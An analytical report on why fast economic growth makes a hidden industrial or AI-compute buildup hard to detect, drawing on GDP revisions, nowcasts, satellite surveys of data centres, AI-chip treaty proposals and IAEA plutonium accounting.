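A quarter's GDP describes, on average, the middle of that quarter, so the first estimate is about two and a half months old when it appears. Sometimes it is older. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) came out on 23 December instead of 30 October because of a government shutdown. Input-output tables are often five years old or more. The table below gives the size of the economy when each figure appears, as a multiple of its size in the period the figure describes.

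| Figure | Age when it appears | 3% growth | 30% growth | Doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GDP estimate | 2.5 months | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GDP estimate delayed by the 2025 shutdown | 4.3 months | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Input-output table | 5 years | 1.16 | 3.7 | 32 |

If output doubles every year, a five-year-old input-output table describes an economy 1/32 the size of the present one. An observer who knew the growth rate could scale up the old figures. But if the observer knew only that growth had been between 30 and 50 percent a year, five years of scaling would give a range of 3.7 to 7.6 times the old total. Scaling also can't correct the mix of industries, which shifts heavily towards machinery in Binder's model.

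Revisions matter less at present. The United States reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. For the first quarter of 2026, BEA cut its estimate from 2.0 to 1.6 percent, and later raised it to 2.1 and then 2.5 percent. For the third quarter, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure from 3.4 to 4.3 percent within a month. That change equals only about 0.2 percent of the quarter's output, far too little to hide the 4 percent buildup in the earlier examples. If revisions stayed in proportion to growth, a first estimate of 30 percent would become 38 percent, and the level of output would be off by 1.5 percent after a single quarter. BEA (2026) also typically reopens the previous five years of data each autumn, so corrections continue for years.

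Statistical agencies also remove the usual seasonal pattern, which they estimate from earlier years. Suppose factories normally produce 5 percent less in December because workers take holidays, and the agency adds this back. Once robots run the factories through the holidays, the adjusted figures will show a false 5 percent surge every December. The agency will need several years of new December data to correct its estimate.

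New products also make real output hard to measure, because statisticians divide spending by a price index and a new product has no earlier price to compare with. If spending on a new kind of robot doubles in a year while its price halves, output of that robot quadruples. But if the index does not yet include the robot and other prices hold steady, statisticians will record only a doubling. Counting robots or kilowatt-hours directly avoids this problem.

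### The output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which an economy's output is above or below its trend. Anyone looking for an industrial buildup also has to compare activity with a trend, so the accuracy of output-gap estimates is a good guide to how well observers can estimate that baseline.

Orphanides and van Norden (2001; journal version 2002), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested eight ways of estimating the trend in American output. For each quarter from 1966 to 1997, they calculated the gap between output and trend from the data available at the time, and again from the data available in early 2000. They also calculated it from the early-2000 data cut off at that quarter, to separate the effect of corrected figures from the effect of hindsight. The table covers five of the eight methods, and its third column divides the typical revision by the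 typical size of the final gap.

| How the method draws the trend | Typical revision, percentage points | Revision relative to gap | Quarters with the wrong sign at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant growth rate | 5.1 | 1.32 | 49% |
| Constant average growth, with help from inflation data | 4.0 | 1.09 | 49% |
| Growth rate that changes at a steady pace | 2.9 | 1.07 | 35% |
| Smooth curve through the data (Hodrick–Prescott filter) | 1.8 | 1.11 | 41% |
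| One change of growth rate, after 1973 | 1.8 | 0.69 | 22% |

The revisions were about as large as the gaps between output and its trend. Some methods were no better than chance at telling whether output was above or below trend. Most of the error came from not knowing the trend. With the smooth curve, correcting the data typically moved the estimate by 0.7 percentage points, while adding later data moved it by 1.6. Better statistics alone would therefore not have helped much. Adding information about inflation didn't help either, because the more complicated models had more unknown values to estimate.

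The most accurate method had an advantage because Orphanides and van Norden let it account for the slowdown in American growth after 1973. They did so only from 1977 onwards, since they judged that economists could not reasonably have accounted for it earlier. A delay of about three years did limited harm in an economy growing by 3 percent a year. In an economy that doubled yearly, output would grow eightfold before economists recognised that the trend had changed.

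All eight methods also underestimated the gap at the peaks of booms. The smooth curve's estimates were 2.4 percentage points too low at the peaks, compared with 0.3 on average over the whole period. This is probably because the curve bends to follow recent data, so it counted part of each boom as trend growth. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds that the central bank's own later estimates are no longer too low on average, but that revisions are still as large as the gap itself.

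### Nowcasts in the pandemic

The pandemic broke many of the relationships between data series that nowcasts depend on. On 10 July 2020, the New York Fed's nowcast of second-quarter GDP growth was −15.3 percent at an annual rate, as Sengezer (2020) reported in *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 stands at -15.3%*. The first official estimate, released less than three weeks later, was −32.9 percent. The bank suspended the nowcast in September 2021 and released a redesigned version two years later (New York Fed, 2023).

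Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the redesigned model would have produced in 2020. After April's job figures came out, it would have put second-quarter growth at −143 percent, which is impossible because an economy can't shrink by more than 100 percent. Its final estimate would have been about −36 percent, close to the official figure. That is much better than the original nowcast, but nobody could have produced it in the spring of 2020 because economists added the model's pandemic factor later.

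The third quarter is more relevant here because growth briefly reached an explosive pace. The official first estimate was 33.1 percent at an annual rate, and the reconstructed nowcast ended at 24.9 percent, a shortfall of about 1.6 percent of the quarter's output. The detector in the earlier examples could tolerate one such error, but four in a row in the same direction would add up to more than 6 percent, which is larger than the buildup it was meant to detect.

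Accuracy was slow to recover. From late 2020 to early 2023, the reconstructed model's final nowcasts typically missed the first official estimate by about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 before the pandemic. More data also stopped helping, as the final nowcasts in this period were somewhat less accurate than those made a month earlier.

The Atlanta Fed's model, GDPNow, lost less accuracy. The bank's economist Patrick Higgins reports in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025) that the model's average error rose from 0.51 percentage points before the pandemic to 0.65 between 2021 and early 2025. Even so, its nowcasts made 20 days before the official release were only about as accurate as its nowcasts made 80 days before the release had been in the 2010s.

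*Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) reviews formal tests for changes in the relations between economic series. These tests look for abrupt changes at particular dates, but growth that sped up a little every quarter would have no such date. The tests can also find no break even when an abrupt event has occurred. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) applied one of them to Singapore's quarterly growth from 1990 to 2023, which includes the pandemic, and found that a model with no breaks fitted best. Finding no break is therefore weak evidence that old weights still hold.

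### Gold and GDPNow

In early 2025, GDPNow's estimate was too low because the model subtracted imported gold bars like any other import. The model builds its estimate from the components of GDP, which include exports minus imports. American imports of gold bars rose from $2.1 billion in November 2024 to $28.7 billion in January 2025, according to Higgins (2025), in *The Switch*. Official GDP largely leaves out gold held as an investment, because moving a bar into a New York vault doesn't change American production.

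Higgins admits having some trouble at first finding the surge in official data. The main monthly trade report has a line for gold, but the bars were in a different category, "finished metal shapes". A second measure, which BEA publishes later the same morning, included them. Swiss customs data also showed the surge, a week or more before the earliest American trade report, but Higgins left the Swiss data out of the model, partly because they did not come from the US government.

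From 6 March, the Atlanta Fed published a second version of GDPNow that left out trade in gold, and at the end of April this version replaced the original. The final estimates for the first quarter were −2.7 percent from the original model and −1.5 percent from the adjusted one. The first official figure was −0.3 percent, and BEA later revised it to −0.6 percent in *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2025).

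So the gold accounted for only about half of the original model's error. The largest remaining mistake was in inventories, the goods companies hold in stock. GDPNow had forecast that they would add 0.3 percentage points to growth, but in BEA's first estimate they added 2.25. Companies had been stockpiling imports, and BEA had adjusted its March figures to allow for goods missing from the monthly inventory data. Higgins could not tell from the release how large this adjustment was. Other nowcasts were no more reliable. Economist Writing Every Day's *GDPNow* (2025) noted that in mid-April the New York Fed's model put growth for the same quarter at about 2.6 percent, while the adjusted GDPNow put it at −0.1 percent.

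In *GDPNow*, the Atlanta Fed's own account, Pendered (2025) credits the model with drawing early attention to the gold. This seems fair, since something unusual was happening, though not the slump that the nowcast implied. But it took someone who knew how officials classify gold bars to work out the cause. In an explosively growing economy, new products and trade routes would produce many such puzzles at once, and analysts would have less time to solve each one before the economy changed again.

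### Baselines that follow a boom

Observers who constantly re-estimate the baseline from recent data can follow a boom, but a slow buildup also gradually becomes part of the baseline. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they look for outbreaks in daily counts of hospital visits. C2, a widely used American method, compares today's count with the average of seven earlier days, skipping the two days just before today. As Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) explain in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, this gap prevents the first days of an outbreak from raising the baseline.

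Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, measured how much the two-day gap helps. They added 310 kinds of simulated outbreak to real data from hospitals around Seattle, starting each one on many different dates. Every method raised an average of one alert per 100 days. The method with a seven-day baseline detected 34 percent of the outbreaks without the gap and 39 percent with it. A model that used three years of history and adjusted for weekdays, months, holidays and a steady trend detected 54 percent.

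The best model found 85 percent of outbreaks where hospitals normally saw two patients of the relevant type a day, but only 28 percent where they saw 60. Outbreaks spread over more days were also harder to find. An industrial buildup of fixed size is likewise harder to detect as the economy around it grows.

A longer baseline can improve detection by giving a more stable estimate of the noise. Tokars and colleagues found that lengthening the baseline from 7 to 28 days raised detection from 52 to 62 percent in data from military clinics. But under explosive growth, a longer baseline includes older data, from when the economy was smaller, and any gap between the baseline and the period being tested makes the observer extrapolate further.

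In this illustration, a buildup adds 1 percent to an indicator every year, on top of ordinary growth. The observer predicts each year's reading by taking an earlier reading and extending it at the average growth rate of the three years before it. That earlier reading is last year's if there is no gap, or the one from three years ago if there is a two-year gap. The last two columns show by what percentage the actual reading would exceed the prediction if there were no noise.

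| Year | Total added by the buildup | Excess without a gap | Excess with a two-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 4% | 0 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 5% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 6 | 6% | 0 | 0 |

With the gap, the excess grows to 3 percent before it fades. This is still too small to trigger an alarm, because with 2 percent noise in each reading, the difference between reading and prediction would vary by about 3.4 percent without a gap and 4.9 percent with one. By the sixth year, neither method would show anything unusual. If the rest of the economy had grown by 30 percent a year, the buildup would by then equal nearly 30 percent of everything the indicator measured at the start.

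The last two columns would look the same if nobody were building anything unusual and ordinary growth had risen from 30 to 31.3 percent a year. An observer with a single indicator cannot tell these cases apart, whatever gap or baseline length they choose. They need other evidence of what ordinary growth should be.

Some surveillance systems also correct suspicious readings before adding them to the baseline. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* combines this kind of filter with a ten-day gap. The filter keeps a flagged outbreak out of the baseline, but it can't keep out a buildup that grows too slowly for the system to flag.

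### Faster data and AI analysis

Faster data would remove most of the publication lag. If output doubles every year, the economy grows by 16 percent during the wait for the first GDP estimate, but by only 1.3 percent during a one-week wait for faster data. Electricity meters look the most promising, since they are quick and measure a physical quantity that needs no price index. Card payment data are also quick, but they mostly cover household purchases, while a buildup consists largely of purchases between companies. Satellites can show construction, though someone still has to decide which of many new buildings are unusual.

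Fast data still need a baseline. Daily data have weekly and seasonal patterns, and the best model in the Seattle study needed three years of history to account for them. The gold episode also shows that early data are of little use until someone understands them.

AI systems can already do much of what professional forecasters do. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models that searched the web and nowcast 16 American indicators every hour until each official release. The test covered releases from December 2025 to May 2026 and gave more weight to indicators that usually move share prices. GPT-5 tied with Bloomberg's survey of professional economists, and the other three models did somewhat worse. The models were strongest on production and housing and weakest on inflation. In a second test in July and August 2026, a team of AI agents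 scored slightly above the professional consensus, while the same model working alone scored below it. These models were already old by then, so newer ones can probably do better.

Text seems to add little to standard GDP nowcasts. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) had language models read text for signs of where the economy was heading and added the results to the nowcasts. Accuracy changed by less than 3 percent in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The study also found that, outside 2020 and 2021, predicting that GDP would grow at its past average rate was at least as accurate as using the standard models. Relying on the past average therefore does little harm in a stable economy, but that average would be badly wrong under explosive growth.

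The live test also measured only how well AI can predict official figures. An AI system that did this perfectly would remove the lag but reproduce every mistake in the figures. AI could also help with some of those mistakes, for instance by routinely comparing American trade data with Swiss customs records. A hidden buildup is harder to estimate, because no official release ever follows to show whether the estimate was right. Developers would have few real cases for testing such a system and little data for estimating its weights.

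## Finding an unusual site among many new construction projects

Satellite images avoid several weaknesses of economic statistics. They can be days old instead of months old, they cover countries that publish very little, and nobody revises them later. They also show individual sites, so an observer can notice a new factory without estimating the growth of the whole economy. But an unusual site is hard to pick out during a boom, because thousands of other buildings are going up and many of them look alike from above.

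### From images to alerts

The simplest way to detect construction is to compare two images of the same place from different dates and mark whatever has changed. This marks far too much, because crops, shadows and water levels also change. Construction is easier to identify from a sequence of changes, in which builders clear the ground, foundations and walls appear, and the site eventually stops changing. Recognising this sequence requires many images, often spread over more than a year.

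SMART, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, was the first large attempt to automate this kind of search worldwide. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, by Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, sets out its rules. Given a region and a period, an algorithm must return the outline and dates of every heavy construction site larger than 8,000 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch. Factories, power plants, warehouses, offices and schools count, but detached houses, roads, resurfaced roofs and solar farms don't. Excluding solar farms suited a programme about buildings, but it would miss much of the new capacity in an economy that expanded on solar power.

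The programme drew on four sources of images, which differ in sharpness and in how often they show the same place.

| Source | Finest detail | Time between images |
|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 15 m | about two weeks |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5–10 days |
| Planet | 3–5 m | 1 day |
| WorldView | 0.3–0.5 m | 1–6 months |

The sharpest images are also the rarest, so detectors usually search in two stages. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, built for SMART.

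1. It combines each satellite's images into one per year, which removes most clouds and seasonal changes.
2. A neural network scores every spot for how much it looks like construction.
3. The system outlines the high-scoring areas and discards any smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than 8 square kilometres.
4. It estimates start and end dates from the yearly scores.
5. It fetches images with 2-metre detail for the remaining candidates, redraws the outlines and labels the phase of construction. Candidates that show neither site preparation nor active building drop out.

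An analyst can then review the remaining sites, but several settings in this procedure suit past construction better than a boom. The upper size limit of 8 square kilometres presumably removes errors, since few real sites are that large. But Meta has announced a data centre, Hyperion, on land almost the size of Manhattan (about 59 square kilometres), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. If the system outlined Hyperion as a single site, it would discard one of the largest building projects in the world.

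Yearly images can also come too late to show a site under construction. The average site in the SMART data took about two years to build. Among the large data centres in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 12 months (planned) to 3.6 years. A site built in 12 months could go from bare ground to full operation between one yearly image and the next.

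### How often the detectors are wrong

Few error rates from SMART are public. The satellite company BlackSky built another of SMART's detectors, and *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) shows examples of sites that detector found but gives no error rates. The best published results are in *WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024), which reports tests of the first, wide-area stage in 17 regions using only free images from Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2.

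The main measure, F1, combines the share of real sites that the detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The best model averaged 43 percent. If the two shares were equal, it would have missed 57 percent of the sites, and 57 percent of its flags would have been wrong. Results ranged from 71 percent in the best region to zero in the worst. On average, false detections covered 2.5 percent of the land without relevant construction. In a country of 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of South Korea, that would be nearly 2,500 square kilometres.

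The same model did well on another measure, with a 98 percent chance of scoring a random example of construction above a random example of anything else. Both results can be true because ordinary land is much more common than building sites. The regional figures also show this. In the region with the highest F1, false detections covered 11.5 percent of the ordinary land. In one American region they covered only 1.1 percent, yet F1 was below 8 percent, probably because there were few real sites to find.

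A well-funded observer could probably do better today than these figures suggest. The model is small and a few years old, and it had no sharp images to help reject false candidates. But the test was easier than early warning in one respect. To judge a place at a given date, the model could use images from up to three years before and three years after, and someone who wants early warning doesn't have the later ones.

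Researchers are now trying to automate more of the analyst's job. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model to look at dated images and state what a site is for, such as a data centre. The team has prepared about 2.3 million image-pair comparisons for training but has not yet published test results.

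### Why more construction means more false flags

Suppose, as an illustration, that a country starts 1,000 large construction projects a year and that one of them is a dangerous buildup. A detector always flags the dangerous one. Its false-alarm rate is 2 percent, so it also flags 20 of the 999 ordinary sites. One flag in 21 is then real. (A thousand sites is a modest number. One SMART region around Dubai, only 400 square kilometres in size, had more than 30 a year.)

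If the number of sites grows by 40 percent a year for five years and the detector stays the same, there will be about 5,400 sites. The detector will wrongly flag 108 of them, and only one flag in 109 will be correct. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. Its last column gives the false-alarm rate the detector would need in the fifth year to keep one flag in 21 correct.

| Yearly growth in new sites | New sites after five years | Flags for each real one | False-alarm rate needed |
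|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 21 | 2% |
| 3% | 1,159 | 24 | 1.7% |
| 30% | 3,713 | 75 | 0.54% |
| 40% | 5,378 | 109 | 0.37% |
| 100% | 32,000 | 641 | 0.06% |

If one analyst needs a week to clear each flag, clearing 21 flags takes about five months and clearing 109 takes just over two years. By the end of those two years, the number of new sites has doubled again.

This arithmetic assumes that checking does not grow as construction does. If the number of analysts also rose by 40 percent a year, they would take no longer to reach each flag than before. AI systems could plausibly provide that growth for work done on a screen, though site visits would be harder to increase. The example also assumes that the number of dangerous sites stays at one. If a would-be dominant power had to build in proportion to the economy, it might need five sites after five years, and about one flag in 22 would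 be real, nearly the same share as at the start. So the argument that power is relative helps here as well, provided the buildup involves more sites or bigger ones.

If the detector missed the dangerous site half the time, all its flags would be false in those cases, so analysts could clear every flag without having shown that the country was free of buildups.

A second, independent check helps a great deal. Suppose that sharper images rule out 95 percent of the ordinary sites that the first test flagged, and always keep the real one. In the fifth year at 40 percent growth, five or six false flags remain, and roughly one flag in six is real. But the two checks have to make different mistakes, and whether they do depends on what is being built. For example, a search for cooling equipment can easily distinguish a data centre from new warehouses, but it doesn't help to find one particular data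 centre among a thousand others.

### Counting data centres from above

AI data centres are a good test of these methods because their capacity is already growing very fast and outsiders can check some estimates against permits and company statements. The non-profit research institute Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public record of them. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers usually start by looking for possible sites in announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases, then examine satellite images.

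In one case, they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, zoomed in, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, as when they were searching for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

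Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. It has cooling units around the building or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units also allow an estimate of size, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A researcher at the institute told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team often has little other information about a site's power. It counts the units and fans, estimates the capacity of each unit from manufacturers' specifications, and calculates

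power of the computing equipment = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

Specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same figures. They expect four out of five estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying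 equipment can cause larger errors. When the researchers mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

An error of a factor of 1.4 is tolerable for ranking the world's largest sites but much too large for detecting a modest addition. If a company declared 300 megawatts and built 350, the estimate could not show the difference.

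When the survey launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By 16 September 2026, it covered 86 sites and 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December it reached 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because it is hard to estimate what fraction of a fast-growing total the survey has found. Epoch AI's latest count lists 96 sites with a combined 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, an average of about 200 megawatts each.

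Most of the missing half is not deliberately hidden. The researchers look for the largest sites first and leave out most data centres that opened before 2024, and they say that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share. Some of the gap also comes from growth. The record for the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a survey has to keep expanding just to hold its coverage steady. Coverage rose by only about two percentage points between September and the latest count, even though the survey added ten sites.

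Even a complete map of data centres would not show who is using them. Companies often rent computing capacity from one another under secret contracts, so Epoch AI sometimes can't identify a data centre's users. Images would therefore not show whether existing capacity had been diverted.

### Announcements and schedules

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, used two case studies to test what satellite images can show. The first was a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 its builder, Khazna, said that it had broken ground and would open the centre in the third quarter of 2025. The images confirmed that construction had started. By April 2025 Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. That month it also announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier showed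 unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August.

The second case was xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. Its permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image in October showed 12. The excess was unusually easy to detect because observers knew where to look and could compare their count with the permitted number, so growth elsewhere in the economy made no difference.

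The Federation of American Scientists is much less hopeful about finding unknown sites. In its report, it describes satellite images as well suited to tracking construction at known places but poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic. Recent sharp images also cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, which is a serious obstacle for outsiders. A government could easily afford them, and would find interpreting them harder than paying for them. At $1,000 an image, monthly pictures of all 5,400 sites in the earlier example would cost about $65 million a year, while Epoch AI puts the capital cost of data centres at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

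Many projects besides Ajman run late. Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that developers planned to complete 140 data centres in 2026, with 16 gigawatts of demand, and that 30 to 50 percent of them would be late. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), up to 11 gigawatts of that year's planned capacity still showed no sign of construction in February, although such projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a similar estimate, based on satellite images, that the companies dispute. Careful forecasters can also overestimate how quickly capacity will grow. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that xAI's Colossus 2 would have the capacity of 1.4 million H100 chips in 2026, but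 a year later the institute counted 1.1 million.

Delays on this scale make two otherwise sensible methods unreliable. The first is to flag any site that falls three months behind its published schedule. If 40 percent of ordinary projects do so, this rule flags 400 of every thousand. The second is to use announcements as a baseline, which works poorly here, as it did for the gas-fired power plants mentioned earlier. If the late projects in Sightline's estimate were of average size, that baseline would have been 5 to 8 gigawatts too high for 2026, and several undeclared sites as large as any in the world could have gone unnoticed.

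### How small a site can observers find?

Some researchers still consider the search manageable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty under which the United States, China and their partners would locate the world's AI chips and monitor their use. They consider this practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier AI development takes thousands of them. Images would be one of many sources, along with supply-chain records, electricity data, intelligence services and whistleblowers. The data-centre survey gives their view some support, since Epoch AI argues that operators can hardly hide the massive chillers a large site needs.

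Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a treaty on AI chips into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They argue that finding undeclared chips will fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip).

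Below that size, cooling equipment becomes ordinary and the number of candidate buildings rises steeply. The table applies the earlier example's 2 percent false-alarm rate to their figures and again assumes one real target, which the detector always flags.

| Smallest site of interest | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide at least this large | Flags for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers | 335–1,325 | 8–28 |
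| 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 | 200–600 |

The counts are estimates from 2023 and probably too low. Even so, reducing the size limit a hundredfold gives an observer roughly 25 times as many data centres to consider, the same increase as nearly ten years of 40 percent annual growth. The true number of candidates is larger still, because a 0.1-megawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. The effects of growth and shrinking size also multiply.

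The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes largely from one automated classifier, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test and missed the four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They point out that a one-megawatt site can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels. But by their figures, only 3 percent of American commercial buildings have central chillers, about the same share as the smaller buildings with cooling towers. The equipment is common only at the smallest sizes, where 43 percent of buildings have something similar. The limit may therefore be somewhat below 10 megawatts, but it still seems right that smaller sites are harder to find. Deliberate concealment further lowers the odds of detection at any size.

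The two papers disagree less than they first appear to, since Scher and colleagues never claim that satellite images alone would be enough. Images alone could not enforce the treaty they propose. It bans more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, about one six-hundredth of the smallest number of chips that satellites can reliably find. It also bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If H100 chips ran at half their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, 10,000 of them would reach that total in roughly 28 hours, 1,000 in 12 days, and 100 in about four months.

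An observer most needs to know whether the size of a dangerous site rises or falls as the economy grows. For factories and machines it probably rises, because power depends on how much others have. The observer can then raise the minimum size of site to examine every year and ignore most new construction. This partly applies to computing too. In mid-2024 the leading data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a site at the satellite limit had a tenth of their capacity. A site of that size now has less than a hundredth of the capacity of Colossus 2, and would matter much less in a race to have the most computing power.

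But better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for any given ability, and better chips fit more computing into each megawatt. If the danger is an AI system that crosses some fixed level of ability, wide-area searches would become harder, because the sites that matter would get smaller while the number of ordinary ones grew. Koopmanschap and Barten see one way to limit this problem. If authorities tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the treaty began, and later growth would not make that search harder.

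## Fixed thresholds

The methods so far compare an indicator with an estimate of what is normal, and fast growth makes that estimate unreliable. A fixed threshold is a trigger set at an absolute amount, such as a weight of plutonium or a number of chips, that stays the same as the economy grows. It does not depend on an estimate of what is normal, so an observer can use it without a growth forecast or years of past data.

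A fixed threshold can also correspond directly to harm. A bomb needs the same amount of plutonium however many reactors the world has. A fixed number is also easy to write into a treaty, because all parties know in advance what would violate the treaty. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that uses fixed thresholds for both chips and training runs.

A fixed threshold can still fail when the economy grows fast. Measurement errors may become larger than the threshold, ordinary activity may exceed it, or better technology may make an amount below it dangerous.

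### Measurement errors that grow with the flow

Nuclear inspectors have used a fixed threshold for almost fifty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, a different body from the IEA) checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Its threshold is the *significant quantity*, which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that an expert advisory group proposed the first detection goals in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines.

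The threshold is hardest to apply at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. Nobody can count plutonium in a solution, so inspectors compare the plant's books with what they measure. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. The books then show 600 kg. If inspectors measure 590 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. Every quantity in the sum has a measurement error, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone took plutonium. In some years, the same errors will make the plant seem to have gained plutonium.

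If the combined standard error is 1 percent of the flow, it comes to 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. Inspectors who accept a 5 percent false-alarm rate have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. To push the measured shortfall past that line 95 percent of the time, the real loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore

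3.29 × relative error × throughput = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg.

This is enough for about 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure of 8 kg per bomb. If someone took 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nothing were missing.

Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument in 1990 about the plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. He calculated a smallest detectable loss of 246 kg and concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goal at large plants. Lyman (2005) reassessed the argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and found that it still held. The IAEA had used a looser goal, based on what its measurements could detect, but apparently dropped it by 1991. Lyman suspects that this helped to hide how poor the measurements were.

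Lyman also argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airports have since the September 2001 attacks. But even with a 20 percent false-alarm rate, the smallest detectable loss in the example would still be about 200 kg.

Growth makes the problem worse because the error rises with the flow while the threshold stays at 8 kg. The table extends the example by five years, still with one balance a year and a 1 percent error.

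| Yearly growth in throughput | Throughput after five years | Smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect | In significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
| 3% | 9,270 kg | 305 kg | 38 |
| 30% | 29,700 kg | 977 kg | 122 |
| 100% | 256,000 kg | 8,420 kg | 1,053 |

The table assumes one plant handles the whole flow. If the industry grew by adding plants of the original size, the error at each would stay at 80 kg, but inspectors would have more plants to visit.

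### More frequent balances, cameras and seals

One remedy is to calculate the material balance more often, so that less material flows through between measurements. With weekly balances, the plant in the example handles 154 kg per period and the error falls to 1.5 kg. Inspectors could then set the alarm high enough to keep the chance of any false alarm in a whole year at 5 percent, and still reliably detect a sudden loss of 7.3 kg. That is just below the significant quantity, but a single year of 30 percent growth would raise it to 9.5 kg, which is above it. The calculation is also optimistic, because it leaves out errors in measuring the stock inside the plant.

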